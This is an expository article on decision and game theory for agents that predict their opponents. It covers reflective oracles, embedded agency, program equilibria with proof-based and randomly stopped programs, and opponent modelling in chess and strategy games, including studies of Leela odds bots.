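Reflective oracles avoid the paradox because they can answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. For this program, the oracle returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so both answers are allowed. If a program might run forever without producing output, the oracle also assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, consistently for every program that queries it.

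The construction of the set takes three steps:

1. The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with access to the oracle and a supply of random numbers. This includes all ordinary computable strategies, deterministic or random.
2. Each player puts a positive weight on every strategy in the set and predicts with the weighted average. Another program with access to the oracle can carry out this averaging, so the prediction belongs to the same class as the things it predicts.
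3. To find the best reply, a program compares the values V(a) and V(b) of two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. It constructs an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle returns 1 and the player chooses a.

The best reply is therefore in the set, and every other player has given it a positive weight. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random and the player may act at random. This lets rational players of matching pennies learn to randomize.

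Wyeth and colleagues explain why neither impossibility result applies to the set. One doesn't apply because the set violates purity. The set contains a strategy that works through a list of all programs, asks the oracle in round t what program number t would do, and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set is somewhere on that list, so in some round the deterministic strategy takes an action that the list-based strategy would never take. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because the set doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers in the payoffs, and because the oracle can influence the exact values enough to create the ties that Foster and Young's random amounts rule out.

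No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a program could calculate the oracle's answer to a question about itself, with no randomness left, and contradict it. However, Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer. At stage k, their program considers trial answers to the first k questions and checks them by running the programs they concern for k steps. If it can't extend the answers to the next stage without contradiction, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Each answer eventually settles, but the program can't determine when. An agent that has to move now can use the current guess, without knowing how accurate it is.

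### Unknown games and a shared oracle

The players also have to know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know the rules, or even that another player exists. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three, and player 2 could do much better by playing the opposite of player 1's sequence. But if both players have priors under which any change of behaviour seems very likely to lose them all future payoffs, they never experiment and never find out that they were wrong, even though their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

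Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. This forces it to try actions that it thinks are probably mistakes. If all the players use this method with the same reflective oracle, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1 in any computable game.

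In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, filled several gaps in the earlier paper. That paper had claimed that its set of strategies met Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for known repeated games, but its proofs dealt mainly with Thompson sampling in unknown games. The new paper constructs a suitable set of strategies and proves the claim. It also handles any finite number of actions and no longer requires players to know that the others are Bayesian.

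Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge the weakest assumption, which is that all the players use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can settle ties and fill in missing probabilities differently. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how separate people could come to share one, and suggest that members of a common culture or parts of a single mind might come closer. In an ordinary chess game, the construction shows that two learners can have consistent beliefs about each other, but it doesn't give either of them a usable prediction.

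In the work described so far, an agent usually treats its own policy as separate from the world it is learning about. Meulemans and colleagues instead have the agent predict its own future actions together with everything else, so its own behaviour can be evidence about others that work in a similar way. If such agents have a grain of truth, they converge on a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with the other players'. This can differ from a Nash equilibrium, most obviously when an agent faces a copy of itself. The paper also proves that a prediction method called the Reflective Universal Inductor exists, as an alternative to reflective oracles.

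### Opponents stronger than the agent

Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about. A club chess player facing a grandmaster is less powerful than the opponent they are trying to predict. If the player could write and run a program that found the grandmaster's moves, they could play those moves themselves and be just as strong. The grandmaster's true policy is therefore not in any list of candidates the player can use.

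As in the earlier example of Magnus Carlsen, the player can still predict the result but not the moves. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. The prediction can even be numerical. Under the Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to compare players, someone rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 0.09 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2.

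In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, an observer estimates the probability of each move that the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov might make, and a machine plays by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. Even if the estimates are well calibrated, so that moves given a 25% chance occur a quarter of the time, the machine would be far weaker than Kasparov. Suppose that in each of ten critical positions the observer can narrow Kasparov's move down to four equally likely ones, of which only one is good. Kasparov might find the good move all ten times, but the machine would do so in only about one game in a million.

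An agent that used these probabilities in place of π would therefore simulate a Kasparov who often blunders, and would expect to win games it has every reason to think it will lose. With unlimited computing power, its predictions of moves and results would have to agree. It could multiply the probabilities of the moves to get the probability of a whole game, or add up the probabilities of all the games that begin with a move to get the probability of that move. A real player can't add up so many games, and can predict results well while predicting moves poorly.

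A player who moves at random is hard to predict, but almost anyone can expect to beat that player, so unpredictable moves alone are not a sign of strength. Unpredictability also depends on the observer, since someone with a strong chess program and the computer it runs on could run the program to find its next move.

Knowing that the opponent is stronger gives the agent a way to check its simulation. If White's model implies that a much stronger player has just given away a queen for nothing, White has probably missed something, but still has to search the position to find out what.

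## Simulating an opponent that is simulating you

Suppose two players must choose their moves at the same moment, and each has a copy of the other's program. Both programs, A and B, follow the same rule: run the other program to see what it will choose, then make the best reply. When A starts, the following happens:

1. A needs B's choice, so it starts a copy of B.
2. The copy of B needs A's choice, so it starts a copy of A.
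3. The copy of A needs B's choice, so it starts another copy of B.

Each copy starts another and can't finish until that one does. After a thousand calls, the computer holds a thousand unfinished programs and has not chosen a move, and a faster computer would only run out of memory sooner. The same thing happens when B starts.

Chess avoids the endless regress because the players take turns. If White's program runs Black's on the position after each candidate move, and Black's program does the same with White's, each call starts one ply later than the last, so the calls stop when the game ends. By then the two programs have searched every line of play, about 10^154 by the estimate given earlier. The regress returns when both players commit to a choice without seeing the other's, for example when each prepares an opening the night before.

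### Two correct predictions can contradict each other

Even if the programs could stop, they might have no consistent answer. Foster and Young's argument about matching pennies also applies here. In that game, player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict correctly and both make the best reply, because the loser would have predicted the other's choice and switched its own.

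*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. Any map they see will be wrong. In matching pennies, the players can avoid this problem by tossing fair coins. Each can then correctly predict "heads with probability 1/2", and neither has a reason to change. Reflective oracles also rely on randomizing. But randomizing works only if the opponent can't predict the outcome. If a program computes its "random" numbers from a stored starting value, an opponent who has that value can compute them too.

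### An opponent with no computable best reply

An agent can have trouble even when its opponent isn't simulating anything. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either takes $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). Each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns $4 and the other earns nothing. The players repeat the game forever, and each cares only about their own long-run average earnings.

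*Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) proves that some program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a best reply that no program can carry out. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives a construction that also covers many other games. For the prisoner's dilemma, it works as follows.

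The opponent uses a numbered list of all possible programs. It cooperates as long as the agent does, but treats rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests. In test n, the agent should cooperate if program n outputs 0 when given its own number as input, and defect if it outputs anything else. If the program never stops, either move is acceptable. The opponent doesn't have the right answers when it sets the tests, so it runs the programs in the background, for a few more steps each round. It defects forever once it finds a wrong answer, or if the agent defects outside a test.

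An agent that passes every test averages $3, because the tests become too rare to affect the average. An agent that fails one eventually faces permanent defection and averages at most $1. The best reply is therefore to pass every test, but no program can do that. For any program the agent might use, someone could write a second program that takes a number n, plays out the match through test n, and outputs 1 if the agent cooperates there and 0 if it defects. This second program also has a number, k. If the agent cooperates in test k, program k outputs 1, so the agent should have defected. If the agent defects, program k outputs 0, so it should have cooperated.

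According to Dargaj and Simonsen, Fortnow and Whang later found a fast-running opponent of this kind against which no program can even get close to the best payoff. Nachbar and Zame (1996) proved in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that best replies can also be uncomputable when later rounds count for less.

There is no best reply to some opponents. In one of Dargaj and Simonsen's examples, the opponent withholds its generous move until the agent gives a signal. If the signal comes in round 9, the opponent is generous in nine rounds out of ten, and if it comes in round 99, in 99 out of 100. Waiting longer always raises the agent's average payoff, but an agent that never signals earns nothing extra.

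Matching pennies doesn't have this problem. An agent that knows a deterministic opponent's program can run it one round ahead and win every time, whatever the opponent does later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's best possible payoff depends on the opponent's future moves, which depend on what the agent does now. The proofs also apply only to games that never end. Chess does end, so White could in principle compare all its own lines against a known program, but there are about 10^77 of them, too many to compare in practice.

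### A model that has to contain the agent

Demski and Garrabrant describe a different limit, which applies to agents that are part of the world they act in, as most are. They conclude that such an agent can't hold a complete model of its world, because the model would have to include the agent, its memory, and therefore the model itself. A person playing a video game doesn't have this problem, because they are outside the game and could, with enough memory, hold all of it in mind.

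As an argument about storage, this is incomplete. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own source code. It contains a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with the template. Demski and Garrabrant use the same device in an example where an agent and the universe around it each refer to the other's code. A description can also be much shorter than the thing it describes. Suppose a world consists of 1,000 bits, 100 of which are the agent's memory. If the other 900 alternate between 0 and 1, the agent can store that pattern in a few bits and add a reference to itself.

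Compression works only if the world is regular. The 900 outside bits can be arranged in 2^900 ways, but the agent's memory has only 2^100 possible states, so most arrangements can't have a description of their own. An agent that doesn't know in advance which regularities to expect will usually have to leave something out.

Neither compression nor quining helps with time. Suppose the agent takes n steps to decide, and that those steps include running its model of the world, step by step, up to the moment of its decision. Because the model contains the agent, the run includes all n of the agent's steps. The agent then needs at least one more step to use the result, so n would have to be at least n + 1. To predict its own decision before making it, the agent needs a shortcut that skips some of the steps. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the exact physics and starting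 state of its universe but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. They call this logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply.

Unlimited computing power doesn't remove the problem. Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment but is not computable itself. Meulemans and colleagues point out that its hypotheses therefore exclude any environment containing a second AIXI, so neither agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the other.

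### Programs that read each other's code

Most research on avoiding the regress uses program games. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium, a term from a 2004 paper by Tennenholtz, is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Players have no reason to cooperate in an ordinary single-round prisoner's dilemma, but they may have one if they submit programs that can read each other's code.

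The simplest solution, which needs no simulation, is a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Against this program, a player earns $3 by submitting a copy and at most $1 by submitting anything else. But the players have to agree on every character. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. Looser checks are easy to fool. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the words and defected anyway.

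Tennenholtz proved that programs of the exact-copy type can sustain any payoffs that the players can produce by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least the amount that the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, this minimum is $1. In Oesterheld's example, one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, they average $1.80 and $3.40, and neither player gains by withdrawing. In a strictly competitive game such as chess, the only result that gives both players at least their minimum is the value of the game under perfect play. Publishing a program can't make both players better off in such a game, and Oesterheld observes that trading firms, which are often in a similar position, prefer to hide their programs.

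### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a way to keep mutual simulation from running forever. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose two such programs meet with ε = 0.1. The first has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs the second, which has the same 10% chance, and so on. The chain has an expected length of 1/ε = 10 program runs, including the first, and only about one chain in 200 goes beyond 50. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it ran, so the two programs always cooperate with each other.

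A program that always defects against this one earns an average of $1.30, because it gets the extra $3 only in the 10% of cases where the other cooperates without running a simulation. Cooperating earns $3, and with these payoffs it remains the best reply for any ε below 2/3. The opponent can't cooperate only in simulations, because it receives the same input in a simulated run as in the real one. Oesterheld likens the method to tit for tat, with the simulated run in place of the previous round.

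Small differences in the code no longer matter, because only the other program's behaviour counts. But each player must still be able to run the other's actual program, that program must stop, and there must be time for the whole chain. If each program also searches for a minute before passing on its result, the average chain takes ten minutes.

Random stopping doesn't make matching pennies predictable. Suppose each program shows heads with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates the other and makes the winning reply. If p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads, then p = 0.1 + 0.9q and q = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − p). This gives p ≈ 0.55 and q ≈ 0.50, and player 1 wins about 50.03% of the time. Both programs stop, but each simulates the other using different random numbers from those in the real run, so its prediction is hardly better than a guess.

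### Proving what the opponent will do

A program can also reason about its opponent's code without running it, much as a mathematician can prove that a program prints only even numbers. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects.

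Two FairBots might seem certain to fall into the same loop, because each has to prove something about the other's search for a proof. But they cooperate, thanks to a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument for FairBot:

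1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can establish this from FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This version of FairBot may search forever. Critch showed that the argument still holds if each program checks only proofs up to some maximum length, which can differ between the two programs but must be high enough. Oesterheld proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that there is also an equilibrium in which one player submits a proof-based program, the other submits a randomly stopped one, and both cooperate.

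The main assumption is that someone can prove useful things about the opponent's code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that this is possible for a large neural network, although a program can still simulate one (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024).

An agent can also be misled by proofs about itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 or a $10 bill. It looks for proofs of what each choice would earn, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more. Consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5, and the second half would then be true because the agent never takes the $10. A proof of the statement would make it true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the smaller bill.

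### Capping the depth

A program can also limit how many simulations it nests. At level 0 it plays a fixed default, and at every higher level it simulates the opponent at the next lower level. This always stops, but it works only if the opponent's program accepts a level as input or the agent can write simplified versions of that program.

In matching pennies, a player who simulates an opponent reasoning one level lower predicts correctly when the opponent really does stop at that level. Only one of the players can be right about this. If player 1 reasons to level 5 and player 2 to level 4, player 1 simulates player 2 correctly, but player 2 wrongly simulates player 1 as reasoning to level 3.

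A known cap also undermines cooperation. Suppose both programs in a prisoner's dilemma run at level 5, cooperate by default at level 0, and at every other level simulate the opponent one level down and copy its move. One player could instead submit a program that defects at level 5 and cooperates at every lower level. The other program would simulate it at level 4, where it cooperates, and so would cooperate too, earning nothing while the defector earns $4. This works because a program can tell from its level whether its run is real or simulated, and random stopping hides that information.

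### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Oesterheld's program can safely run only one simulation per call, which is a problem with three players. If each program stops immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents, each call starts an average of 2(1 − ε) more. With ε = 0.1, that is 1.8, so the number of simulations tends to grow. A call finishes if it stops immediately or if both of its simulations finish, so the probability h that it ever finishes satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The relevant solution is h = ε/(1 − ε), which is about 11% for ε = 0.1.

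Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the program choose its depth first. It reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 until one falls below ε, and its depth is the count of numbers before that one. At depth 0 it acts immediately. At greater depths it runs all the players' programs with the beginning of the list removed, which puts them at smaller depths. It then responds to their actions as if they were the history of a repeated game. The programs finish with probability 1, and storing the results of repeated simulations keeps the expected running time finite.

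If all the programs read the same list, they can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game allows, provided each player gets strictly more than its floor. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. Hiring a lawyer stops a defector only if two pirates do it, and then all three get 9. With a shared list, if one pirate defects, the other two respond in the same runs, so the pirates can sustain full cooperation.

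Without a shared list, the programs draw their depths separately, and one may detect a defection that another misses. This doesn't matter when each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on one player's action, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. In such games, programs with separate lists can still sustain any payoffs that are above the floors and that the players can reach by acting independently. In other games, the random-depth programs can't sustain some of these payoffs, though a different simulation may do better.

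In one example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who receives double and can either keep all $6 or return $4. The random-depth programs can't sustain sending and returning. But player 2 can submit a program that always returns $4, and player 1 can submit one that simulates player 2's program twice and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times. One simulation wouldn't be enough, because player 2 could earn more by returning $4 with probability 3/4. Player 1 would then send the money 3/4 of the time, and player 2 would keep an average of $3 each time, so it would average 3/4 × $3 = $2.25 overall, more than the $2 it earns by always returning $4. With two simulations, that average falls to about $1.69.

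No such trick works for the pirates. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation. Each run of such a program has a depth, the greatest number of simulations nested inside it, and other programs can detect a defection only by running at a greater depth. Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose she defects whenever her depth is at least t. To make this unprofitable, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect at those depths, and to deter him, pirate 1 would have to reach depth t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the choice of t. Exact-copy programs can still sustain the 10-10-10 split, because if one pirate changes her code, both of the others see the change and hire a lawyer every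 time.

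## Choosing which opponent to put in the simulation

An agent rarely has its opponent's source code, so it usually has to substitute an assumption for π. The table compares the five main choices.

| Assumed opponent | What the agent needs | What it can gain | How the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst case, which always makes the reply that hurts the agent most | The rules and enough time to search | A guaranteed result | The agent passes up wins against weaker players |
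| A copy of the agent | Its own program | A reply to every move, with nothing to learn first | The copy overlooks whatever the agent overlooks |
| One nominal opponent, such as another chess program | A program at least as strong as the real opponent | A search with one reply to each move | The real opponent finds a better reply |
| A model fitted to human play | Many games by similar people | Wins from positions that are lost in theory | The real opponent doesn't make the expected mistakes |
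| A weighted mixture of programs | A list of programs with a weight for each | Predictions that improve during the game | The real opponent isn't on the list |

### Betting on a mistake

Suppose White has to choose between two moves. Move A is solid, while move B sets a trap that backfires if Black sees it.

| White's move | Chance of winning if Black errs | Chance of winning if Black doesn't err |
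|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If Black errs with probability e, move B wins with probability 0.9e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.2 + 0.7e. This is more than 0.5 when e is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43.

White never sees e and has to estimate it, but an error in this opponent model lowers White's chance of winning only if it changes White's choice of move. If White believes e is 0.6, it expects to win 62% of the time with B, and so plays it. If e is really 0.3, White wins only 41% of the time with B, compared with 50% for A. If White instead believes e is 0.3 when it is really 0.6, it plays A and wins 50% of the time instead of 62%. But if White believes e is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, its chance of winning is unaffected, because B is the better move at both values.

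### The worst case

Minimax compares the lowest number in each row, 0.5 and 0.2, and always plays A.

Cautious play can make it impossible to get ahead. *Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments* (Borghetti, 2008) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors tournament. A player who chooses each object with probability 1/3 scores zero on average against anyone. If everybody does this, luck alone decides the ranking. To do better, a player has to predict the choices of an opponent who plays differently.

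In chess, the guarantee also depends on a complete search. Borghetti points out that chess players can only approximate the best play, so even a player who tries to be safe can be exploited.

Even a complete search can leave several moves tied. If chess is a draw with perfect play, many first moves probably preserve the draw. A *minimax-optimal* player never makes a move that worsens the theoretical result, but it can choose any move that preserves it, including one that leads to an unpleasant but drawn position. Such a player would never lose a drawn position, but it might draw nearly every game against a strong program such as Stockfish.

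An *expected-value-optimal* player chooses the move with the highest average score against its current opponent, counting a draw as half a win. It would make a move that loses in theory if it knew the opponent would miss the refutation. It might regularly beat Stockfish by steering towards positions that Stockfish misplays, but lose to a minimax-optimal player, who would refute the same moves. Elo ratings can't describe this, because in the Elo model a higher-rated player has better prospects against everyone.

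A player can combine the two approaches by first discarding every move that worsens the theoretical result, then choosing the one that gives the opponent the most chances to go wrong. Suppose White has two moves that both draw, and Black has 30 replies to each. Only one reply loses after the first move, while 29 lose after the second. Minimax rates the two moves as equal, but even a 1% chance that Black plays a random move breaks the tie, because White then wins about 0.03% of the time with the first move and about 0.97% with the second.

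### A copy of the agent

A chess program that stops its search early has to judge its opponent's replies with its own evaluation function. In *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, Goodman and Lucas (2020) therefore class ordinary minimax search as an "own policy" model, in which the opponent uses the same algorithm as the agent. This assumption requires almost nothing extra, since the agent already has the program, and it gives a strong agent a strong simulated opponent.

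However, both sides of the simulation then have the same blind spots. Suppose White doesn't see how Black can escape the trap after move B. A copy of White playing Black doesn't see it either, so it always errs and B appears to win 90% of the time.

The same thing can happen during training. A Go or chess program that learns only from games against itself gets no evidence against B if no copy ever finds the escape. A hostile opponent who can play thousands of practice games against the finished program can search for such positions. That opponent only has to learn how to reach them and what to do next, and may otherwise play badly. The programmers can add the lost games to the training data, but correcting the program's play in those positions doesn't prove that there are no others.

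### One nominal opponent

The agent can also use a different program to supply Black's replies. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, built a chess player out of two existing programs, or engines. One is the nominal opponent, and the other evaluates positions. To choose a move, the combined player takes four steps:

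1. It lists every legal move in the current position.
2. It runs the nominal opponent to get one reply to each move.
3. It runs the evaluator on each resulting position.
4. It plays the move that leads to the best evaluation.

If ν is the nominal opponent's policy and V is the evaluator's score for White, White chooses the move a with the highest value of

V( T( T(s, a), ν(T(s, a)) ) ).

This is the expression for a full emulation with ν in place of π. It turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. With 30 legal moves on each side, White evaluates 30 positions instead of 900.

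Gundawar and colleagues tested the player against two strong engines, Stockfish and Komodo Dragon. In the matches below, the same engine served as evaluator, nominal opponent and real opponent. With exact prediction, the real opponent always played the nominal opponent's reply. With approximate prediction, a separate copy of the engine chose the real reply, which sometimes differed.

| Engine's time limit | Stockfish, exact | Stockfish, approximate | Komodo, exact | Komodo, approximate |
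|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 7.5–2.5 | 8–2 | 8.5–1.5 | 7–3 |
| 2 seconds | 5–5 | 5.5–4.5 | 6.5–3.5 | 6.5–3.5 |
| 5 seconds | 5–5 | 10–10 | 6.5–3.5 | 6–4 |

The combined player lost no games in these matches. Exact prediction had no clear advantage over approximate prediction, which is encouraging for an agent that can't copy its opponent.

But most of the matches had only ten games, so a score such as 5.5–4.5 is weak evidence that one side was stronger. The real opponent also got only as much computation as the combined player used on one of its legal moves, and a typical position has about 30 legal moves. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from modelling the opponent and how much from the extra computation.

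A simpler version without the nominal opponent allows a partial comparison. It evaluates the position after each legal move from Black's point of view and picks the move that leaves Black worst off. It beat Stockfish 6.5–3.5 at half a second and drew 5–5 at two seconds, so the nominal opponent added at most a point or two in ten games. Gundawar and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from examining every legal move at the first step, where an ordinary engine skips some.

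Gundawar and colleagues warn against using a weak nominal opponent. If that opponent replies poorly to a bad move by White, the evaluator rates the resulting position as good for White, and the player chooses the bad move. In the earlier example, a nominal opponent that always falls into the trap makes B look like a 90% win. They recommend using an engine that plays at least as well as the real opponent.

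Even strong engines led to occasional mistakes, so a "fortified" version compares its chosen move with the one the evaluator would have played alone, and switches if the evaluator rates that move higher. Against Stockfish at five seconds with exact prediction, this changed the score from 5–5 to 5.5–4.5.

### What a wrong model costs

Goodman and Lucas used many more games to measure how much a wrong opponent model hurts an agent's play. Their game was Ground War, a simple strategy game in which two sides move forces around a map and fight for control of its 8 to 10 locations. The simulated opponents followed fixed rules. A cautious one attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders by ten to one, a moderate one attacked at three to one, and an aggressive one needed hardly any advantage.

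Two planning methods were tested, each with 50 simulations per decision. *Plan evolution* starts with a sequence of up to four actions, changes it at random, simulates the result and keeps the change if the score improves. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree from simulated games and spends more time on promising branches.

In the first experiment, the planners faced the cautious opponent, and Goodman and Lucas varied the odds at which the simulated opponent would attack. They ran 2,000 games for each version of the model. Plan evolution benefited from the model only when those odds were nine or ten to one. At any lower odds, it did better when the simulated opponent never moved. Tree search did better with any of these models than with none.

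They then held tournaments with 500 games between each pair of players. The table gives some of the win rates, in per cent.

| Model used by the planner | Plan evolution, against the moderate opponent | Plan evolution, tournament average | Tree search, against the moderate opponent | Tree search, tournament average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate opponent (correct) | 65.4 | 51.7 | 63.4 | 51.6 |
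| Aggressive opponent (wrong) | 52.4 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 51.7 |
| Opponent that never moves | 62.8 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Copy of the planner | Not entered | Not entered | 54.0 | 54.5 |

For plan evolution, the correct model of the moderate opponent gained 2.6 percentage points over no model, while the aggressive model lost 10.4. For tree search, the correct model gained 10 points and the wrong one caused no loss. The copy had the best average among the tree-search players, though it did much worse against the moderate opponent than the correct model did.

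The averages depend partly on who entered the tournaments, since many of the other players used the same planner with a different model. The players also took only a millisecond or two per decision, and Goodman and Lucas rated their play at the level of a good novice.

Assuming a motionless enemy works well, perhaps surprisingly. Goodman and Lucas thought that plan evolution might rely too much on predictions several actions ahead, while tree search spends most of its effort on the next action. To check, they shortened the plans from four actions to one. A wrong model still did harm, so reliance on distant predictions can be only part of the explanation.

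### Models fitted to human players

When the opponent is a person, the agent can estimate e by fitting a model to the games of human players in general, or to those of one individual if it has enough of them. The *'AI chess' directory* lists two papers from 2020 by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, one on making a superhuman chess program behave more like people and one on personalized models of chess players.

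A model of human players has to reproduce their mistakes, so it should be no stronger than they are. White can safely expect an error that the real opponent is likely to make. The warning about weak nominal opponents applies to errors that the real opponent won't make, because expecting those gets White into trouble.

Handicap chess shows how much a player can gain from human errors. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that uses a neural network, and its developers run several versions on Lichess that start without a queen, a rook or a knight. These versions would almost certainly lose every game against perfect play.

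Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a network the developers specialized for such games. Grandmaster Sadler observes that keeping up the tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves. Leela often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing more pawns, to get winning chances.

The handicap makes such gambles more attractive because a player who is already losing gives up little if the model is wrong. Suppose a solid move from a position without a queen would win only 5% of the time, while a trap would win 40% of the time if the opponent errs and never otherwise. The trap is better if the chance of error exceeds 1/8.

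Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the handicap versions had played over a million games by 6 December 2025, about 698,000 of them without a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela was by then beating grandmasters by large margins in rapid games while playing without a rook. In faster blitz games, a person needed to be almost as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against Leela without a queen. Another version gives up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that strong grandmasters can beat this version in blitz but typical ones cannot.

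These are the developers' own summaries, and the results also depend on the program's general chess strength. A better test would compare it with a strong engine built for ordinary chess. Players report that Stockfish, which usually beats Leela in ordinary chess, is much easier to beat than Leela when playing without a queen. If this is right, most of Leela's advantage in handicap games comes from choosing positions that people misplay.

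Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, compares playing against Leela to playing while tired, because he keeps blundering. He adds that when he does win, the game doesn't seem to have been very difficult. One would expect this from a program that relies on its opponent's mistakes, since it has no other way to win if the human doesn't make them.

### A weighted mixture

An agent that can't settle on one model can use several. For each plan, it calculates

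sum over p of P(p | moves so far) × E(p),

where p runs over the candidate opponent programs. P(p | moves so far) is the weight of program p after the agent has applied Bayes' rule to the moves it has seen, and E(p) is the plan's expected result against p. The agent follows the plan with the highest total.

Suppose White thinks Black is equally likely to be a careful player, who errs 10% of the time in positions like this one, or a careless player, who errs 70% of the time. The average chance of error is 40%, just under 3/7, so White plays A.

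If Black has already made one such error, the weight of the careless player rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.05) = 0.875, and the chance of another error rises to 0.625. B then wins about 64% of the time, so White should set the trap. If Black had found the right move instead, the chance of an error would have dropped to 0.25, and White would have had more reason to play A.

White has to keep the candidates separate throughout the simulation. Suppose a plan works only if Black errs twice in a row. The careless player makes both errors with probability 0.49 and the careful one with probability 0.01, so the plan's average chance of working is 0.25. Using the average chance of error both times gives only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is too low because the first error is evidence that Black is careless, which makes the second more likely. The simulated Kasparov described earlier was too weak for a similar reason.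 The machine drew each move independently, although a player who finds one difficult move is likely to find the next.

Goodman and Lucas describe an earlier study of the card game Spades that supports using mixtures of opponent models. A correct model of the opponent gave the best results, but a wrong one could lead to major losses. A mixture of three models held up better against unknown opponents. A wrong model sometimes helped, though, because it led to moves that the opponent's own model didn't predict.

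The agent has to simulate its plans against every program on the list, so each added program makes planning slower. Even a long list doesn't help if it omits the real opponent, as happened to the agent that mistook an alternating pattern for coin tosses.

### Limiting the losses from a wrong model

A *restricted Nash response* is a compromise between trusting a model of the opponent and preparing for the worst case. The agent finds the policy with the best average result against an opponent assumed to follow the model with probability p and otherwise do whatever hurts the agent most. When p is 0, the agent prepares only for the worst case, and when p is 1, it trusts the model completely.

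Suppose the model predicts that Black errs with probability 0.6. Then B is worth 0.62p + 0.2(1 − p), which is more than A is worth only if p is greater than 5/7.

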